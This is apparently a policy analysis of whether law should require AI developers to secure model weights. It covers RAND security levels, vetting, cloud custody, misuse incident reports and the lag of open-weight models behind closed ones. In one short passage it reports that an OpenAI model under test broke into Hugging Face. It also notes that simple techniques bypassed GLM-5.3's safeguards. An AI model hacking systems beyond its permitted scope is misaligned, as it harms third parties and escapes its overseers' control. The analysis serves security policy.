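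RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, both could be right about different systems, because a strict limit suits internal research much better than a busy commercial service. A strict limit also doesn't stop a rival from collecting a model's ordinary answers and training an imitation on them.

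Strict limits also hinder research. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which would be a serious drawback for a company that can't fit all its chips in one place.

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, so even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for regular use with weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial AI chips still fell short of SL5 in 2026. Some depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Developers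 cannot fix either problem themselves, because the manufacturer has to design the protection into the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues also propose that companies vet staff according to the sensitivity of their work, from basic checks at the lowest of five tiers to interviews with the employee and their referees at the top two. Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. They would intensively monitor the people with the most access and restrict some of the work those people could do after leaving. These measures intrude on employees' privacy and could make hiring harder.

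Private vetting may still miss a spy, since companies lack some of the information and legal powers that governments have. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine vetting with a rule that two people must authorise sensitive operations on weights.

### When cloud companies and deployers hold copies

A developer's own defences do not protect copies of its model weights on another company's machines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude models available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It also lists versions for US national-security work on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret information. Each additional host probably means more buildings to protect and more suppliers and employees to guard against.

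Adding hosts does not always weaken security. RAND notes that organisations gain many basic protections by using a modern cloud provider, and a large cloud company may guard a data centre better than a young AI developer could. A small deployer that runs a model on its own equipment with a small security team is a greater danger. At SL3, RAND expects a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and a developer could apply the same rule to deployers.

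Preventing theft and monitoring for misuse can also conflict. The national-security versions of Claude ran on closed networks for users with at least a Secret clearance, but Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor their use. Those weights are probably harder than most for an outsider to steal, but an authorised user could misuse the model without Anthropic noticing.

Encryption tied to approved hardware could give developers some control over copies held by others. In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer gives the deployer an encrypted file without the key. When the deployer starts the model, the chips send signed evidence of the hardware and software in use. A key server releases the key only if this evidence meets the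 conditions the developer approved. The developer can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on real chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. The public demonstration is a much less convincing test of security because it runs on an ordinary computer with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The software passes all 91 of its public tests, which show that the program follows its own rules. The tests do not check the cryptographic evidence from AI chips or show whether the hardware can resist an attack.

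An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can produce evidence that looks genuine, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind. This is a serious limitation because the deployer may have the chips in its own building. Withdrawing access also does not erase weights that someone has already copied in readable form. The system should still stop a careless deployer from moving a model to an unapproved machine, whereas a contract can only forbid it.

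### What a law could require now

RAND's experts largely agreed about the protections for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mainly about details at SL3. Legislators could therefore make SL2 the minimum for every holder of a leading closed model's weights, and add the SL3 protections against insiders. At a minimum, a holder would have to:

- keep weights only on monitored servers, with a list of every copy and of everyone who can read it
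- require two people to approve any copy or transfer
- run a programme to detect insider threats
- pay outside specialists to attempt a theft, and give a regulator the results
- refuse to give weights to any organisation with weaker security.

Some parts of the SL5 draft need no new technology. A law could require developers to run only tested and approved code on systems that can read the weights, and to control entry to the rooms that house those systems. The restriction on code would burden developers because the draft also bans interactive programming on those systems, and researchers often work that way.

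Other parts are not ready for a legal deadline. Developers cannot buy chips with all the required features. Thiergart and colleagues also say that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model, and that private vetting may be inadequate without government help. For these parts, a law could require preparation, such as a site plan, a contract with a chip designer or a dated schedule.

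A detailed list of required protections can become outdated or encourage companies to do only what is on it, as happened with encryption at some hospitals. RAND warned about this risk and did not intend its security levels as a complete standard. But a purely general duty lets a company believe it is secure when it is not. A better law would name the class of attacker that a holder must be able to stop, set a short list of minimum protections, and require simulated thefts to test them. Testers should report the weakest route separately, because excellent protection against hackers does not stop an employee from walking out with a copy.

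### What developers promise and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These cover models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 includes filters on users' requests as well as measures against theft, and is different from RAND's similarly named SL3.

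The policy recommends stronger security for more dangerous models, such as those that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons or could replace Anthropic's own researchers. It suggests that the whole industry would probably need roughly SL4 for these models. It also recommends limits on what any insider can do, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally. Its commitments include maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and funding research into unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. It reported in April that this research had started.

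In an earlier, firmer version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones.

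This is a reasonable argument against pausing unilaterally, but a weaker one against improving security, which a company can often do without stopping work. It is also one of the better arguments for a legal duty. If competition prevents Anthropic from promising SL4, a law that applied to all its competitors would remove the obstacle. A law in one country would remove it only partly, since some competitors are foreign.

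Nevo found the 2025 safety frameworks of two other leading developers even weaker. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. Companies may do more than they promise, particularly if they want to hide their defences from attackers. RAND's experts believed that many organisations already had many of the protections, mostly at the lower levels, but this was an informed opinion rather than the result of an audit.

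No public audit appears to have established which RAND level any leading developer meets. The outside reviews of Anthropic cover other questions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did not test whether anyone could steal weights. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, that a trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so.

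One incident suggests that developers' own assurances are not enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that contractors at outside firms had used a flaw to access Anthropic's models for unauthorised work. The access stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside Anthropic alerted the company. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic acted within 90 minutes of learning about the problem. But a company that missed unauthorised use for weeks might also miss other intrusions, so an inspector would want to test how well it detects them.

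### Whether it is worth resisting states

Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 protections would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and companies would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

Past attacks support the pessimists' view. Attackers have breached US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite their heavy investment in security. States also reuse tools they have already developed, so a new operation may cost them much less than it would anyone else. They can also make repeated attempts and need only one to succeed.

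Even so, making theft more expensive should reduce the number of attempts. RAND estimated that the most capable states could each run more than 100 operations a year at $10 million each, but only a handful at $1 billion each. A state willing to spend $100 million a year stealing models could pay for ten of the smaller operations every year, or one of the larger ones every ten years. A company that moved from SL3 to SL4 would therefore force such a state to choose its targets much more carefully. However, a leading AI model might well be one of the few targets a state considers worth the price.

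Securing model weights could reduce misuse even without stopping the most capable states, because SL3 and SL4 would keep out criminal groups and less capable governments. A criminal group might sell a stolen model to anyone, while an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret. The service could still use the model for its own cyberattacks, but the capability would probably spread to fewer people.

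The case for making companies pay for SL5 is weaker. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them and private partners help run them. Public spending seems reasonable, since protection from foreign intelligence services is usually a government's job. Nevo would build the capacity first and decide later which models need it. This avoids slowing research on models that turn out not to be dangerous.

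### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

A thief who cannot get the weights may try to learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND study published in July, examined how companies could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI models. It drew on consultations with 20 experts and identified 44 routes by which this know-how could leak, including six that RAND added to its earlier list.

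A company can keep weights on a few servers, but its know-how is also in documents, messages, laptops and people's heads. A researcher could reveal an important idea in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect know-how. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees. They considered human sources the most serious threat, including staff who accidentally gave away secrets at conferences or social events.

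The study's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know everything about an important technique. At the lower levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the fourth level, employees would face strict rules on foreign travel and have to report certain relationships. At the fifth, they could not work on protected ideas from home and might have to live on site. Experts disagreed about whether these measures were worth the damage to research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams.

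Stolen know-how is harder to misuse right away than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power to train a model with it. It is therefore of little use to a fraudster, but a foreign developer could use it to improve several generations of models, and might then publish one for anyone to download. The study cites research showing that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a leaked technique could save a competitor a lot of time and money.

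A duty to protect weights could block the most direct route for criminals but do less to preserve a developer's lead over a well-funded rival. Extending the duty to know-how would be far more intrusive, because a regulator would have to consider whom researchers talk to and where they travel, as well as who can copy a file.

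## Incident reports: how people who misuse AI obtain it

In nearly all the misuse that AI developers have documented, people used a hosted model through an ordinary account or access stolen from a customer. No public report appears to trace an attack to stolen weights. A duty to secure weights could therefore affect only a tiny share of everyday misuse, probably under 1%. It might affect a much larger share of the rare attacks that would do the most damage, because those could depend on a model that attackers can get only by stealing its weights.

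### What developers have counted

The largest detailed set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used Claude to develop malware. OpenAI counts operations instead of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams, hacking and covert propaganda. Later cases are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American personas for an influence campaign and used ChatGPT to write code to manage their social media posts.

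Some attackers use a hosted model at somebody else's expense. An API key is a code that lets a program send requests to a hosted model and bills the key's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six hacking groups, four of which stole keys or login details for AI services:

- A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.
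- Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- A third group switched to its victim's keys as soon as it had stolen them.
- A fourth offered cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and sold the login details it took from them.

A stolen key saves the attacker money and also makes their activity look like the owner's. Anthropic says that its own systems were not breached and that the keys came from its customers. Those customers hold no weights, so a duty to secure weights would not apply to them. Requiring businesses to protect their keys would probably reduce this kind of misuse more than requiring developers to secure weights.

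| Route to the model | What public records count | Could a duty to secure weights block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber study; over 40 networks disrupted by OpenAI | No |
| Stolen or resold hosted access | Four of the six hacking groups in Anthropic's 2026 report | No |
| Open-weight models | No count exists | No |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) | At least one case in Anthropic's 2026 report | No |
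| Stolen weights | No confirmed case of misuse | Yes |

The first two rows overlap, since a group may begin with its own account and later steal a key.

### What developers cannot see

These counts don't show shares of all misuse, because a developer sees only what happens on its own servers and publishes only some of that. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about them, and Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report are notable rather than typical. Investigations also depend on luck and outside help. For example, OpenAI began looking into the Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp.

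Anthropic (2025) argued that its cases probably reflect wider patterns. That is plausible for other hosted models, although OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that one attacker may use several models at different stages, so each developer sees only part of the operation. The argument doesn't extend to open-weight models, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

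Private use may already be common among criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a capable open-weight model matters more to criminals than a restricted one, because they can run teams of hacking agents on their own machines. Private use is also cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, the UK government body that tests AI models, compared the cost of one long simulated attack. The attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

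Victims can seldom identify the model involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that stores weights. Hugging Face could not identify the model responsible in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The model became known only when OpenAI came forward, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Someone who loses money to a fraudster will usually know even less about the software involved.

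The 832 accounts were all on Anthropic's own service, so they could not have included a stolen copy running elsewhere. In a random sample of all misuse that size, finding no stolen weights would put the true share below about 0.4%. Because these accounts are not such a sample, any estimate has to make an assumption about the cases nobody sees. If developers see only one case in ten, and one in a hundred of the unseen cases involves stolen weights, the share would be 0.9%. One in a hundred is probably too high, since a thief would need a lot of expensive hardware to run a leading model, while hosted access is easy to buy or steal and smaller open-weight models are free to download. For everyday misuse, s in the earlier four-factor formula is therefore likely to be well under 1%, compared with the 10% in the invented example.

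### Copying a model through its answers

The only malicious use Anthropic found of its most capable models between December 2025 and August 2026 was one case of illicit distillation. Distillation leaves the weights on the server, so even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent it.

Distillation matters here mainly because it may help open-weight models catch up, which would sooner give a substitute to someone who had failed to steal a model's weights. How much it helps is disputed. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that in late summer three US security agencies acted against distillation, American developers strengthened their defences, and Chinese developers released no flagship models for more than two months. Some people took the pause as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot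 announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. She Zongming calls this the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot also attributes the earlier Kimi K3 to its own changes in model design.

The example is evidence against the extreme claim, but it doesn't show whether distillation speeds up progress, because Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved or found ways around them. If distillation saves months, limiting it would make a duty to secure weights more useful, since someone who couldn't steal the weights would have to wait longer for an alternative.

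### Two leaks, no confirmed theft

The known leaks of important models date from 2023 and early 2024. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on an online forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model that people soon suspected was Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

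Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to warn that people could use LLaMA for fraud and malware. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a serious attack to either leak. This is weak evidence that leaks are harmless, because both models were far less capable than today's and an attacker's choice of model is hard to trace. LLaMA's leak also brought open access forward by less than five months, since Meta published a successor for anyone to download that July.

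Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and no developer of a leading closed model appears to have confirmed one since. The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen such a model and published it, because users would quickly recognise it, as they did with Mistral's. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one and kept it secret, since the developer may not notice the theft or may not have to report it.

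No thefts have become publicly known in the nearly three years since the Mistral leak, but that record is too short to establish much. The same calculation as for pathogen laboratories shows that, by the usual statistical standard, it rules out only an average above about one known theft a year. If one theft in ten became public, the record would be consistent with as many as ten actual thefts a year, though that many would be surprising.

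People have tried to reach restricted models. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

Another group obtained a restricted model with less effort. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, helped by one who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. They reportedly avoided using the model for attacks. Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.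 *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted a security executive who thought such a leak almost inevitable, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

The forum members used a hosted model, and there is no evidence that they copied its weights. A law that covered only weights would not have applied to the incident. But the Mistral leak and the Mythos case both began with someone at an outside organisation that the developer had trusted, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. Three cases are very few, but they support extending security duties to contractors and deployers.

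### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The force of the displacement objection depends on how soon a blocked thief can download something just as good.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay with an index that combines tests of many abilities. He finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had matched or beaten 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since.

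In December, the best open-weight model's abilities were 93 days old. They had been available only in closed models for 64 days before an open-weight model matched them, and this is the period that matters for displacement. If someone had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on its launch day, the thief's advantage over people who waited for Kimi would have lasted about two months on this measure. The best closed model in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points and had no open-weight equivalent yet.

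Epoch AI, a research group, compares AI models using an index made from cybersecurity tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April, but warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so it was then closer to five months behind.

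Government testers have measured an earlier model, GLM-5.2, in both ways. The US figures in the table come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |
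| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months at release |

CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall, whereas comparing Raschka's and Barry's figures suggests the reverse, so open-weight models are not necessarily further behind in hacking. The difference may depend on which model leads at the time. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), while Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. AISI also found that the cyber lag had narrowed, after being between six and ten months for most of 2025.

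By all of these measures, developers seem to lose exclusive control of a capability within months. Even before then, nearly all the people who would use stolen weights for fraud, propaganda or ordinary hacking would probably switch to other models if they couldn't get them. The people described in Anthropic's 2026 report did serious damage without its best models, so few of them would have needed to steal one.

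### What a few months are worth to defenders

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is the best example so far of defenders using a delay to repair software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations approved to use Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic published this research and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open-weight models.

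Some invented figures show how a theft during that period could have helped attackers. Suppose defenders use a restricted model to repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. After five months, 59% of the original flaws are left. If a thief publishes the model after one month, attackers start with 90% of them, about 1.5 times as many.

Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches them. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, by working backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A five-month delay helps a company that updates its software every few weeks a lot, but it may barely help a hospital that updates a machine once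 a year.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the head start mattered so much. He had argued earlier in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. Then, in October, researchers and companies disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it.

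The quiet first month after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence about an April leak, because defenders had by then been using Mythos for almost five months. The October disclosures are equally hard to interpret, because many of them may be of flaws that defenders found first, as the delay was meant to allow.

### Models with no open equivalent

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren makes a strong form of the displacement objection. He agrees with a joint warning issued in June by the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. On this view, organisations should prepare for attacks instead of relying on developers to contain their models.

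Uren's argument may hold for abilities that open-weight models already have, but it is weaker for the next generation of models. Raschka measures the lag from when a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that developers may have reached the same level earlier in private. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and launches it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, but someone who steals the weights in January has the model's abilities six months before the open-weight model matches them, and for the first three of those months nobody else outside the developer has them.

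The gap could last longer when a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, since the public cannot use even a monitored version. Anthropic had at least one such model in August. But a developer cannot control when its rivals catch up. Whether anyone has matched Mythos depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos, but it was still five points behind on Epoch AI's index in October.

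Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the gap by withholding dangerous abilities. Moonshot did this to some extent with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai planned to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by only two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If more companies withheld dangerous abilities or delayed releases, would-be thieves would have fewer substitutes and a duty to secure closed weights would prevent more misuse, though most of that benefit would disappear if one capable company refused.

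### Everyday misuse and rare catastrophes

A fraudster can use almost any recent model and can replace a banned account in an afternoon. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need weeks of uninterrupted, unmonitored help from the best model available. That kind of help is hard to get through hosted access. Someone who stole the model's weights could get it, but the theft would be unnecessary once an equally capable model was free to download.

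Displacement is a serious objection even here. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology as well as cyber tasks, and refused none of the dangerous tasks an outside evaluator set. A theft would therefore mostly make an unguarded model of a given ability available sooner. If each year with such a model in circulation carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe, six extra months would add about half a percentage point, which is a small probability of a very large loss. Delay could reduce the risk further if governments used the time to prepare, such as by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

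Counting harm instead of incidents can change the estimate of how much a duty could prevent. As an invented example, suppose everyday misuse causes $50 billion of harm a year, and stolen weights account for 0.5% of it, or $0.25 billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an attack that causes $2 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $20 billion a year. If a quarter of that risk depends on stolen weights, they account for another $5 billion. A duty that stopped every theft would then prevent $5.25 billion of the $70 billion in expected yearly harm, or 7.5%, provided that no one switched to another source of AI. About 95% of that benefit would come from reducing the risk of an attack that will probably not happen in any given decade.

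If only 5% of the catastrophic risk depended on stolen weights, the total would fall to 1.8%. Incident reports give some basis for the estimate about everyday misuse, but there has been no catastrophe on which to base the estimate about catastrophic risk.
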